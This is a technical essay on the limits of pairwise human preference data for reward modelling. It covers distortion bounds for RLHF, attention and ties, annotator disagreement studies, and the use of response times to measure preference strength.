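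Some distortion is unavoidable, and the proof uses a population in which every vote is exactly even. For example, let β = 5 and suppose one special answer is worth 1 to 20% of users and nothing to the other 80%, while every other answer is worth nothing to the 20% and 0.1 to the 80%. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but the logistic curve flattens, so it shifts each minority vote only about four times as far from one half (to 99.3%, against 62.2% for the majority). The minority is a quarter of the majority's size, so these effects cancel and every pair splits 50 to 50. Yet the special answer's average value is 0.2, which is 2.5 times the others' 0.08. Because the votes don't distinguish the answers, no method can find the special one among many except by luck.

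In general, if each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 once β is above about 4. Gölz and colleagues then compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that uses no scores. It looks for a policy whose answers get at least half the votes, on average, against those of any rival policy.

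| Method | Distortion with no limit on how far the policy moves | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| RLHF, for large β | between about β and β²/4 | can grow exponentially with β |

The exponential result comes from answers that people rarely compare directly. Suppose that β is 10 and that nearly everyone values answer C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while one user in a thousand values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. C beats A and B almost every time, but B wins about 0.10% of its votes against C because of the few users who value it, while A wins only 0.06%. If C is in almost every comparison, the reward model scores B above A, even though 73% of users would choose A over B. This error does no harm while the policy can produce C. But if the starting model almost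 never writes C, and a KL limit keeps the policy too close to that model to change this, the policy has to choose between A and B. It chooses B, which is worth a hundredth as much as A on average. If pairs are sampled in a correlated way, RLHF's distortion has no bound for a given β.

These are worst cases, and they don't show how often anything similar happens in practice. The exponential example requires C to appear thousands of times as often in the comparisons as A or B, while the starting model almost never writes it. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can get when the compared answers come from the same distribution as the model's own. The β/2 limit is harder to dismiss because it requires only a small group with strong preferences and a large group with weak ones, roughly as in the Pell Grant case.

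Several comparisons from each user could help if the method links them. In the 20% example, linking each user's votes would reveal a minority who choose the special answer nearly every time. But RLHF and Nash learning work from pooled vote shares, so the lower bound still applies to them however many comparisons each user provides.

### Why votes cannot fix the size of a spread

A distributional reward model, which gives each answer a mean and a standard deviation, seems designed for opposed preferences. It should be able to report that people value an answer at 10 or at 0. But Fang and colleagues point out that votes cannot determine the two numbers. Multiply every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive constant c, and the predicted share is

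Φ((c·mean₁ − c·mean₂) / √(c²·sd₁² + c²·sd₂²))
= Φ((mean₁ − mean₂) / √(sd₁² + sd₂²)),

because c cancels. In the earlier example of two populations that both vote 60 to 40, c is 10.

With enough answers to one prompt, votes may show that one answer divides people more than another, but not whether people disagree mildly or strongly about all of them. And since judges compare answers only within a prompt, c could differ for every prompt. If a reward model reports a standard deviation of 2 for an answer about necklaces and 1 for an answer about tax, the votes alone don't imply that people are more divided about necklaces. Any basis for comparing the two figures comes from the network's design and training. Fang and colleagues use extra labels on single answers to supply the missing unit.

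The ordinary Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem only by assuming the same amount of noise for every answer, which fixes the unit by convention.

### Limited attention

Everything so far assumes that judges know what they are voting on. Xing drops this assumption and lets the log-odds of a vote be

default + a × true gap.

The true gap is the difference in value a judge would find after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier a sets how much that difference affects the vote. The default covers influences that don't depend on the true gap, such as the order of the answers or a preference for tidy formatting.

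The formula comes from the economics of rational inattention, which models people who must spend time or effort on each unit of information they take in. If they weigh this against the benefit of choosing well, their choices follow a logistic curve, where a is one divided by the time or effort per unit of information. Xing can derive the formula exactly only in a special case and otherwise treats it as a simplified working model.

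Very different situations then lead to the same vote.

| True gap in favour of A | Attention a | Default in favour of A | Log-odds | Vote for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.2 | 55% |
| −4 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 55% |

In the first row, the answers are close in quality. In the second, A is far better, but judges barely notice the difference. In the third, A is far worse but still wins. The long necklace answer's narrow lead could be like the third row if the answer contains a serious factual error that only careful readers find, and skimming judges lean towards longer answers.

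A vote like this can be maximally random and still give a developer almost no information about which answer is better. Suppose that A is either better by 4 or worse by 4, that both are equally likely beforehand, and that judges have no default. Any single vote is then a fair coin toss to someone who doesn't know which case holds, so its entropy is one bit, the maximum. Learning which answer is better would also provide one bit. A vote supplies 0.87 of that bit at a = 1, 0.007 at a = 0.05, and none at a = 0. Xing shows that for small a, the information in a vote is proportional to a², so halving attention removes three quarters of the information.

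This changes the meaning of the earlier result that close votes measure gaps more precisely than lopsided ones. With 100 votes near an even split, the log-odds have a standard error of 0.20. Converting log-odds to a true gap means dividing both the estimate and its standard error by a. At a = 0.05, a 55 to 45 result gives an estimated gap of 4 with a standard error of 4. Even this assumes that the developer knows a. If they don't, more votes give a more precise estimate of a × gap but can't separate a from the gap.

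A lower value of a also increases the number of votes needed. If the true gap between two answers is 4 in either direction, a single vote at a = 1 is enough to decide which is better with at most a 5% chance of error. At a = 0.05, Xing's bound gives a minimum of 82 votes. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore learn more from a few judges who read carefully than from many who skim.

Xing's most general result is that a developer cannot use votes alone to separate value, attention and defaults. For any values of the answers and any level of attention for each pair, the model fits every vote exactly if each pair's default is set to make up the difference. Without defaults, any values that agree with the majority on each compared pair will fit, given suitable attention. This is not very surprising, because a model with a free parameter for every pair can fit anything. The result mainly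 shows that a developer needs some restriction from outside the votes, such as an assumption that attention depends only on how long the answers are.

### When every majority is right and the ranking is wrong

Uneven attention can also mislead a reward model even when no single vote is misleading. In Xing's example, three answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. The numbers below use one choice of scale.

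| Pair | True gap | Attention a | Log-odds | Vote for the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 55% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 73% |

Judges see clearly that B is better than C, perhaps because C is badly written. A's advantage is subtle, so it hardly shows against either rival. To find the fitted scores, set C's score to 0 and call the other two x and y. Close to an even split the logistic curve is nearly straight, so the condition from the Borda proof says that each answer's predicted margins must add up to its observed log-odds:

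- for A, (x − y) + x = 0.2 + 0.2, so 2x − y = 0.4;
- for B, (y − x) + y = −0.2 + 1.0, so 2y − x = 0.8.

The solution is x = 0.53 and y = 0.67. (Without the straight-line approximation, the scores are 0.52 and 0.63.) The reward model ranks B above A, although A is better and wins both of its votes. The reason is again that the ranking follows Borda count, and A averages 55% of the vote to B's 59%. A developer watching the training loss would hardly notice the error, because the best single scores raise the average log loss by only 0.013, from about 0.65.

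The same failure occurs in the example of opposed preferences, where the votes were 60%, 60% and 90%. Judges who all value A, B and C at 6, 3 and 0 would produce the same votes if they attended to the three pairs at levels of 0.14, 0.07 and 0.73. Opposed preferences would be a reason to ask people how much they care, while low attention would be a reason to give them more time.

The ranking also depends on how often the developer compares each pair. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that Bradley-Terry fitting finds the scores whose predicted vote shares are closest to the real ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. Closeness here means KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If developers compare A with B three times as often as they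 compare the other pairs, A comes out on top again, even though the answers and the judges are the same.

A developer can test whether any set of single scores fits the comparisons. According to Xing, one does exactly when the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons, which is another form of the product rule from Luce's theory. In the example, the log-odds from A to B to C and back to A add up to 0.2 + 1.0 − 0.2 = 1.0, so single scores don't fit. Xing finds a small but statistically significant failure of this kind in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI models.

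Failing the test doesn't identify the cause, since opposed preferences can fail it too. Some patterns are more informative. Si proved that no mixture of tastes can produce votes of 90%, 90% and 60%, but uneven attention can. But most patterns, including the two above, fit either explanation.

Passing the test also proves little. If attention is equally low on every pair, the log-odds still add up to zero and only their scale changes. Judges with a consistent bias can also pass. If they add a fixed bonus for length, the reward model learns the bonus as part of each answer's score. Pukdee and colleagues describe another way to get a perfect fit, which doesn't require any judge to value anything. If the winning and losing answers to each prompt come from two independent sources, such as a good generator and a bad one, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. An answer's score is then the logarithm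 of how many times more probable it is under the good source than under the bad one.

### Conflict within one person

A single judge can also be torn between opposing considerations. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person who has several priorities and cannot always trade them off against each other. Their examples come from the trolley problem, in which someone decides what a runaway trolley will hit. The choice is hard between an old sandwich and a plastic bag because nothing is at stake, and between one's mother and 1,000 strangers because too much is.

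The model distinguishes indifference from conflict by adding up the evidence for each option separately. If the priorities in favour of A have a total weight of 0.02 and those in favour of B have 0.01, the sum is so small that the person is indifferent. If the weights are 0.46 and 0.45, the sum is large and the difference is a tiny part of it, so the person is in conflict. A Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference, which is 0.01 in both cases. With the noise level that Flanigan and Si choose for their simulations, it predicts a vote of about 52% for A each time. They prove that Bradley-Terry and similar models are the special case of their model in which indifference and conflict never occur and each comparison can be judged separately from all others.

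A conflicted person who is forced to choose might pick at random, which moves the vote towards an even split. They might also fall back on a habit, such as always following one priority, and then the vote could be lopsided and look like a firm preference. In the simulations, such habits made learning much less accurate by some measures and modestly less accurate by others. Letting the simulated people report that they were undecided reduced the number of questions needed, because an undecided answer shows that the considerations are nearly balanced.

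Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews from an earlier study of kidney allocation for evidence that real people feel this kind of conflict. Each participant talked through three choices between patients. One participant, choosing between a patient with a dependent who would live 10 more years and a patient without dependents who would live 20 more, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Eighteen participants showed at least one sign of indecision, and eight did so on at least two of their three choices. These counts probably overstate how common conflict is in preference data for chatbots. The signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common when people think aloud about anything, and few choices between chatbot answers are a matter of life and death. Conflict seems most likely where an answer is helpful in one way and harmful in another.

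The paper's other argument concerns preferences about a system's behaviour as a whole. Someone may want an assistant to recommend gold necklaces half the time and silver half the time. They have no reason to choose either answer in a single comparison, because the right choice depends on what the assistant tells everyone else. Their votes split evenly, but they would object strongly to an assistant that always recommends gold. Flanigan and Si prove that if such a preference is perfectly balanced, comparisons of single answers contain no information about it. A slight imbalance can be worse, as in a similar example about sharing out two goods, where a person wants one recipient to get slightly more than half. They lean towards that recipient in each separate choice, so a learner that treats the choices as independent gives that recipient everything.

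The paper assumes that when people can't judge a pair by itself, they weigh the different things the system might do elsewhere. Real judges may do something simpler. Even so, the argument gives another reason why a close vote on a pair need not mean that people care little about the outcome.

### Extra data that could separate the causes

Each cause of an even split should respond differently when developers change how they collect judgments. If the answers are close in value, the same judge will often change sides when asked again, and extra reading time will make little difference. People with opposed preferences will stick to their votes. Judges who overlooked something will move towards the better answer once they have time or help to find what they missed. Several causes can contribute to the split on a single pair, so no single measurement is decisive.

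| Cause of the near-even vote | What it implies for the gap in value | Extra data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers close in value | Small for most judges | Repeated votes by the same judges, with and without more time |
| Opposed preferences | Large for many people; the average can have any size and favour either answer | Votes linked to individuals, and a measure of how much each person cares |
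| Limited attention | Can be large, and can favour the losing answer if judges have a default | Votes after longer study or expert help; possibly response times |
| Conflict within a judge | A small or undefined balance between large considerations | An "undecided" option, and separate ratings for each criterion |
| Preferences about overall behaviour | Undefined for a single pair | Questions about how the system should behave across many prompts |

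## Observed votes: why annotators disagree in preference datasets

Most preference datasets lack the extra data needed to separate these causes, and few include individual votes. Zhang and colleagues obtained and published the individual votes behind two datasets, then read samples of the disagreements to work out why annotators disagreed.

In MultiPref, the dataset with the necklace question, four annotators judged each pair of answers. Each annotator either declared a tie or marked one answer as slightly or significantly better. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators who rated the helpfulness of both answers from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues inferred the annotators' preferences from these ratings, counting a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

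In this study, a pair has "diverging preferences" if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 meet this definition. A 3 to 1 vote counts if at least one of the four preferences is significant, but a 2 to 2 vote doesn't count if all four are slight. The definition therefore leaves out many of the pairs that are close in value according to scaling theory.

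Annotators sometimes strongly prefer opposite answers. In a test set of 500 MultiPref pairs, annotators' preferences diverged on 178, and in 74 of those, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. The same was true of 69 of 576 pairs in HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the disagreements into ten causes, and one pair could have several.

| Cause | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
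|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified task | Which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal against refusal | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
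| Safety | How to handle a risky request | 16% | 0% |
| Compliance against refusal | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a task or say it can't be done | 4% | 4% |
| Errors | Mistakes that some annotators missed or minded less | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of disagreements, and conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotation errors. For example, one prompt was an underspecified request for the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. In one answer, the chatbot introduced itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

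The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes afterwards by reading the answers, without explanations from the annotators. They developed the categories on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of them then labelled 50 more from each to check their agreement, which was moderate (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). If the percentages come from 100 pairs, the 38% for verbosity could be anywhere from about 28% to 48%. The researchers also did not label pairs on which annotators agreed. One answer is nearly always longer than the other, so verbosity explains disagreement only if it is less common among those pairs.

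Errors are probably undercounted. In one HelpSteer2 pair, the user asked for an efficient way to find a generator of a mathematical group. One answer recommended Pollard's rho algorithm and the other the sieve of Eratosthenes, but neither algorithm does this. An annotator who doesn't know number theory has to choose between them on style, and a researcher who doesn't know it could easily attribute the disagreement to style too. Errors would be involved in half of the MultiPref disagreements only if the researchers had missed more than two for every one they found, which seems unlikely. In HelpSteer2, missing one for every one they found would be enough to reach half.

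### What four votes can show

These studies select pairs by the votes of very small panels. If a fraction p of the population prefers the first answer, four judges drawn at random split 2 to 2 with probability

6 × p² × (1 − p)²,

because there are six ways to choose which two of them vote for the first answer.

| Population share p | 2 to 2 | 3 to 1, either way | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
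| 60% | 34.6% | 49.9% | 15.5% |
| 70% | 26.5% | 48.7% | 24.8% |
| 80% | 15.4% | 43.5% | 41.1% |
| 90% | 4.9% | 29.5% | 65.6% |

The votes of four judges often understate or overstate how much the population disagrees. When the population is evenly divided, four judges split evenly only 37.5% of the time and are unanimous in one case out of eight. When 80% of the population agrees, they still split evenly 15% of the time, and at least one judge dissents 59% of the time.

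The share of 2-to-2 pairs that are really contested depends on how common contested pairs are in the dataset. Suppose that in a dataset of 1,000 pairs, the population is evenly divided on 200 and divided 80 to 20 on the other 800. About 75 of the first group and 123 of the second will produce a 2-to-2 vote. A developer who labels every 2-to-2 pair "contested" will mislabel about 62% of them and miss about 125 of the 200 contested pairs.

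Larger panels are also more likely to disagree. If 80% of the population prefers one response, at least one judge dissents in 48% of panels of three and 67% of panels of five. HelpSteer2 mixes panels of different sizes, so its 24% is not directly comparable with MultiPref's 39%.

According to a rule of thumb in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, detecting that a population is not evenly divided takes about 2.63/d² votes, where d is the distance of the true share from one half. That is about 29 votes for a share of 80% and over 1,000 for a share of 55%. With four votes, a developer can't reliably call any single pair contested. But the proportions of unanimous, 3 to 1 and 2 to 2 votes over thousands of pairs can help estimate how common contested pairs are in the dataset.

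### The same person, asked twice

The vote counts also don't show whether annotators disagree because their tastes differ or because each of them is inconsistent. Neither MultiPref nor HelpSteer2 has the repeated judgments from the same annotators that would distinguish the two.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their own choices. Participants compared two chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). When they had first called an answer "much better", they repeated the choice in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) for "slightly better". Random utility models predict a difference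 in this direction, but with so few cases, the observed difference could be due to chance.

Wavering at this rate could produce a lot of disagreement by itself. If someone chooses one answer with probability q each time they see a pair, they make the same choice twice with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 68% when q is 80%. If four people all have this same 80 to 20 leaning, with no difference in taste, at least one of them will dissent 59% of the time, as in the table. This is more than the 39% of MultiPref pairs that diverge. If q varies from pair to pair but people still repeat their choice 68% of the time on average, the figure stays between 56% and 59%.

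The comparison is loose. MultiPref annotators could declare ties, and Zhang and colleagues left out disagreements where every preference was slight. The repeat experiment had only ten participants, and it counted a change to "about the same" as a failure to repeat, so fewer than 32% of the choices may have been real reversals. But the comparison still shows that disagreement at MultiPref's level doesn't establish that people have different tastes. Researchers would need to compare how often people agree with their own earlier votes and how often they agree with each other. If people agreed with themselves 68% of the time but with each other only 55% of the time, that would be a sign of stable differences between people, whereas 68% for both would not. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* can't supply this comparison, because each participant judged answers to their own questions.

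### Votes that measure badly

Annotators sometimes judge the same content so differently that a close choice can't explain the change. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such cases in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100. One person gave the same ordinary reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. The researchers examined 44 cases where someone's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference, and 14 as preferences made up on the spot. As in Zhang and colleagues' study, the researchers assigned these explanations themselves. Because they selected the cases for being inconsistent, the counts don't show how common inconsistency is.

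The paper claims that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The data come from *PluriHarms*, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. They generated versions of existing prompts at eleven levels of harm and chose mostly borderline ones, with about 84% of the final set coming from the middle five levels.

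Since nobody rated the same prompt twice, Ghafouri and colleagues had to measure inconsistency indirectly. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. Someone whose ratings vary as much within themes as across them counts as inconsistent.

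This measure of consistency is questionable because the prompts in a theme are designed to differ in how harmful they are, so a careful rater should give them different scores. Someone who rates every prompt about child harm at 95, including a request for safety advice, will look very consistent. The measure may partly distinguish people who react to the topic from people who react to the specific request. This could also explain why the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average.

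Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn only from the more consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 of 150 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11. Removing the less consistent half therefore flips 11.3% of verdicts. The published figure of 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

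Even 11.3% is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how many verdicts would flip if one removed half the raters at random. That number could be substantial, since so many prompts are borderline. If 52 of 100 people call a prompt harmful, a random 50 of the 100 will have a majority the other way about 27% of the time.

Filtering may also remove real differences in values. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity rated prompts as more harmful, while raters who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ratings. Personal traits and their interactions explain only about 7% of the variation in ratings. But AI safety models predicted people's ratings better when the researchers adapted them to the individual, which would not happen if all the disagreement were noise. If the less consistent raters are more permissive because they hold different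 values, removing them changes whose values the data represent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by their measure would improve a reward model.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) provides more direct evidence of mistakes. Human annotators and language models labelled conversations from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, using detailed written definitions of each type of harm. The researchers examined all 91 cases where the human majority and the AI majority disagreed about intent. They found that annotators had often misunderstood the task and assigned a conversation to one category when several could apply. Annotators had also flagged things that merely sounded harmful, such as death threats with no identifiable target, without working through the definition. These are errors by the standard of the written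 definitions. They cause a split when only some annotators make them. If most annotators make them, the wrong label gets a clear majority, and removing contested items would leave it in the dataset.

### Ties and split votes

Preference datasets commonly count a tie as half a win for each answer. This hides the difference between four judges who all say two answers are equally good and four judges who split 2 to 2, because both results become a 50% vote share and a margin of zero. The difference matters because ties are common. On 141 of the 500 MultiPref test pairs, most annotators declared a tie.

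When every judge marks two answers as tied, this is better evidence that the answers are close in value than a split vote is, because each judge says so directly. It rules out strong opposed preferences among those judges, but not limited attention, since a judge who skims may miss a large difference.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied ties on Chatbot Arena and two related collections of votes, where between 30% and 40% of votes are draws. Rating systems such as Elo, which comes from chess, treat a draw as a sign that the two models are equally good and move their ratings closer together. The researchers went through the comparisons in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. Skipping the updates for draws improved prediction accuracy by a relative 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system, even though the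 results to be predicted still included draws. The largest gain was for Elo on questions about images, where accuracy rose from 42.8% to 45.1%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain came from ignoring draws in particular.

Draws had more to do with the question than with the models. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were about 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, while most other ratings made no significant difference. How close the two models' overall ratings were hardly mattered. (*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* finds that ties are concentrated among models with nearly even votes against each other, which is a somewhat different measure of closeness.)

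Reward models should not ignore ties, even if Elo ratings do, because they rate answers rather than chatbots. If two chatbots both correctly name the capital of France, a draw is little evidence of which chatbot is better, but it is an accurate record that the two answers are equally good.

### Testing for a single score

The same distinction limits what one can learn from Xing's test of Chatbot Arena votes. The test checks whether one score per chatbot could have produced the observed win rates. If so, the log-odds should add up to zero around every cycle of chatbots, apart from sampling error.

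Xing started with 57,477 comparisons, dropped the 31% that were ties, and kept pairs of chatbots with at least 100 remaining votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 chatbots. Xing split the log-odds into a part that one score per chatbot can reproduce and a cyclic part that such scores can't. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total squared size. Sampling error alone creates some of this, so Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot one score, and used it to generate 2,000 artificial sets of votes. The cyclic part averaged 2.5% in these sets and was as large as in the real votes in only about 0.8% of them. Xing therefore rejects the hypothesis that any set of single scores produced the win rates.

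The misfit is small, though. The best single scores lose 0.0034 bits per vote compared with the observed win rates, or roughly 0.0013 bits after correcting for sampling error. Near an even split, that equals an error of about three percentage points in each vote share, or two after the correction. A developer who only wants to predict how often one chatbot beats another would lose very little accuracy by using single scores.

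The result also depends on how ties are counted. When Xing counted them as half wins, the evidence against single scores weakened to a p-value of 0.06, and it was no longer significant when the analysis also included pairs of chatbots with fewer votes.

Each win rate combines many prompts and voters, so even a clear rejection would not show that answers lack single scores. If people mostly compared chatbots A and B on programming questions but B and C on poems, the win rates could fail the test even if every answer had one correct score and every voter agreed on it. Uneven attention or differences in taste could also cause the failure.

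## Response-time experiments: measuring how strong a preference is

Suppose two panels both split 6 to 4 over the necklace answers, but one hesitates over every vote while the other decides almost at once. The hesitant panel probably found the answers close, and the quick one probably contains people with firm, opposite tastes. This inference relies on the finding that people choose faster when the options are further apart. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) cite evidence for it from tasks as different as comparing two numbers, picking a favourite colour and choosing between gambles. People therefore spend the most time on decisions where they have least to gain. The paper's preferred explanation is that people take longer to discover that they are indifferent than to recognise a clear preference.

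### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model, which is standard in psychology, explains how quickly and how consistently people choose. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a simple version with three steps.

1. The judge spends some time taking in the options. This part of the response time doesn't depend on their preference.
2. Evidence starts at zero and then moves up and down at random, with an average speed v towards the option the judge values more. This speed, called the drift, is the judge's gap in value between the options.
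3. When the evidence reaches an upper boundary b, the judge chooses the first option. When it reaches −b, they choose the second. Cautious judges have a higher b, so they are slower but more consistent.

These steps give formulas for the vote and for the mean decision time (not counting step 1):

P(first option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv)),

mean time = (b/v) × tanh(bv), or b² when v is zero.

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a margin of 2bv. In the table, b is 1 and time is in the model's own units. The last column compares how much information a judgment gives about v with and without its response time, if the developer knows b. With twice the information per judgment, a developer needs half as many judgments for the same precision.

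| Drift v | Vote for the first option | Mean decision time | Information with the time, relative to the choice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 186 |

If every judge finds a pair close, timing the judges adds almost no information. The 2024 paper likewise concludes that response times help a lot with strong preferences and very little with weak ones. Times can still be useful for contested pairs, because they can help detect when a population splits evenly even though no individual in it finds the choice close. Here are four ways to get a 60% vote.

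| Cause of the split | Drift | Boundary | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap in value | 0.2 for everyone | 1 | 0.99 |
| Strong opposed preferences | 4 for 60% of judges, −4 for the rest | 1 | 0.25 |
| Large gap that judges barely notice | 0.2 for everyone (a true gap of 4, with attention of 0.05) | 1 | 0.99 |
| Large gap, but judges decide too hastily | 4 for everyone | 0.05 | 0.002 |

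Judges with opposed preferences decide four times as fast as judges facing a small gap between responses. But a small gap and a large one that judges barely notice produce the same votes and response times, because the model depends only on the evidence the judge takes in. Hasty judges could also look like judges with strong preferences if the developer doesn't know how cautious the judges are. Asking the same people again would help to tell these two groups apart.

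### Results that need fewer assumptions

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues study what one can infer from choices and response times without assuming the drift-diffusion model. They let the gap in value between two options vary at random, either between occasions or between people. They assume that a larger gap always leads to a faster choice, but they don't need to know how much faster.

Their example of a misleading majority is a choice between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery that pays 20 with a probability of 1/20. When attitudes to risk vary in a certain way, 60% of choices go to the sure payment. But the sure payment is never worth more than 0.83 above the lottery, while the lottery can be worth up to 2.31 above the sure payment and is worth 0.05 more on average. An analyst who assumes that these differences vary symmetrically around their average would wrongly conclude that the sure payment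 is worth more on average.

Their main theorem gives a condition under which this mistake can't happen. If answer A has at least as many votes as answer B within the first second, within the first two seconds, and so on for every cutoff, then A's average value is at least as high as B's.

1. Larger gaps give faster votes, so the votes for A within a given time come from exactly those judges whose gap in favour of A exceeds some size. The same is true of B, with the same size.
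2. If A is never behind, then for every size, at least as many judges have a gap above it in favour of A as in favour of B.
3. Adding up these shares over all sizes gives the average gap in favour of A minus the average gap in favour of B, so the total can't be negative.

In the lottery example, the fastest choices all favour the lottery, but people choose the sure payment more often overall. Neither option leads throughout, so the theorem is inconclusive.

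The theorem also settles the earlier case, in which two populations both split 50 to 50 but B was better on average in one and A in the other. In each population, the supporters of the better answer care more, so they vote first.

However, the condition must also hold for the final count, so it can confirm a majority or break a tie but can't overturn a majority. In the earlier example where 60% of people gain 1 from A and 40% lose 4, B leads at first but A wins the final count, so the theorem doesn't apply to the case where a developer most needs help.

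If the gaps vary symmetrically, votes are enough to show which of two answers is better, and times can help compare answers that nobody has judged against each other. Suppose that C beats both A and B with 80% of the vote. A Bradley-Terry model would rate A and B equal. By symmetry, the 20% of judges who prefer A to C are matched by 20% whose gap in favour of C is more than twice the average. Judges decide faster when the gap is larger, so these 20% cast the fastest quarter of C's votes. The time by which a quarter of C's votes have arrived therefore measures the average gap. If that time is three seconds against A and two against B, C's average lead over B is larger, so A is better than B. If the variation also has the same shape for every pair, votes and times are enough to predict the exact vote split between A and B, without assuming a logistic or normal curve.

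Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the main theorem's condition identifies the better option whenever a symmetric model generated the data, even with some independent noise in the times. Bradley-Terry is symmetric, so a developer who believes in it loses nothing by using the condition. The condition also holds for data from drift-diffusion models. But the theorems assume that everyone with the same gap takes the same time, apart from such noise. If people who like long answers also read slowly, they will vote slowly for a reason unrelated to how much they care. The theorems also require the distribution of times for each pair, and preference datasets usually have only one vote per pair.

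### An experiment with known differences

To check whether response times track the gap between two options, researchers need to know the size of that gap. Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, each time picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the exact difference between the bars, which ranged from zero to three steps in either direction.

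A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. Responses took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. These results support using response times, but a developer would have to combine many of them. If the four possible sizes were about equally common, identifying one would take nearly two bits, and a single response time supplies about a fiftieth of that.

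People also differed widely in how reliably they chose the better bar. Xing fitted a logistic curve to each person's choices, and the slopes ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. When one bar was a single step better, the least sensitive person would pick it about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a one-step improvement. People may look longer at the option they are about to pick, so this doesn't show that looking changes the choice.

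Xing argues that response times let a developer distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that judges failed to resolve. The experiment doesn't test this, because its largest differences were also the easiest to see, whereas a false statement in the fifth paragraph of an answer is important but hard to see. In the drift-diffusion model, such an error would produce slow votes if judges sense that something is wrong but can't find it. If they miss it completely, they will choose on other grounds, and their speed will depend on those grounds. Xing acknowledges that the task concerned perception rather than preference, and that response time depends on the difficulty of the comparison.

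### Averaging the preferences of anonymous judges

The 2024 paper estimates the gap by coding each choice as 1 or −1 and dividing the average choice by the average decision time. This works for one person who makes many choices, but not for a crowd. Suppose b is 1, and the drift is 1 for 60% of judges and −4 for the other 40%. The average drift is −1, but A gets 53% of the votes and the formula gives about 0.1, which has the wrong sign.

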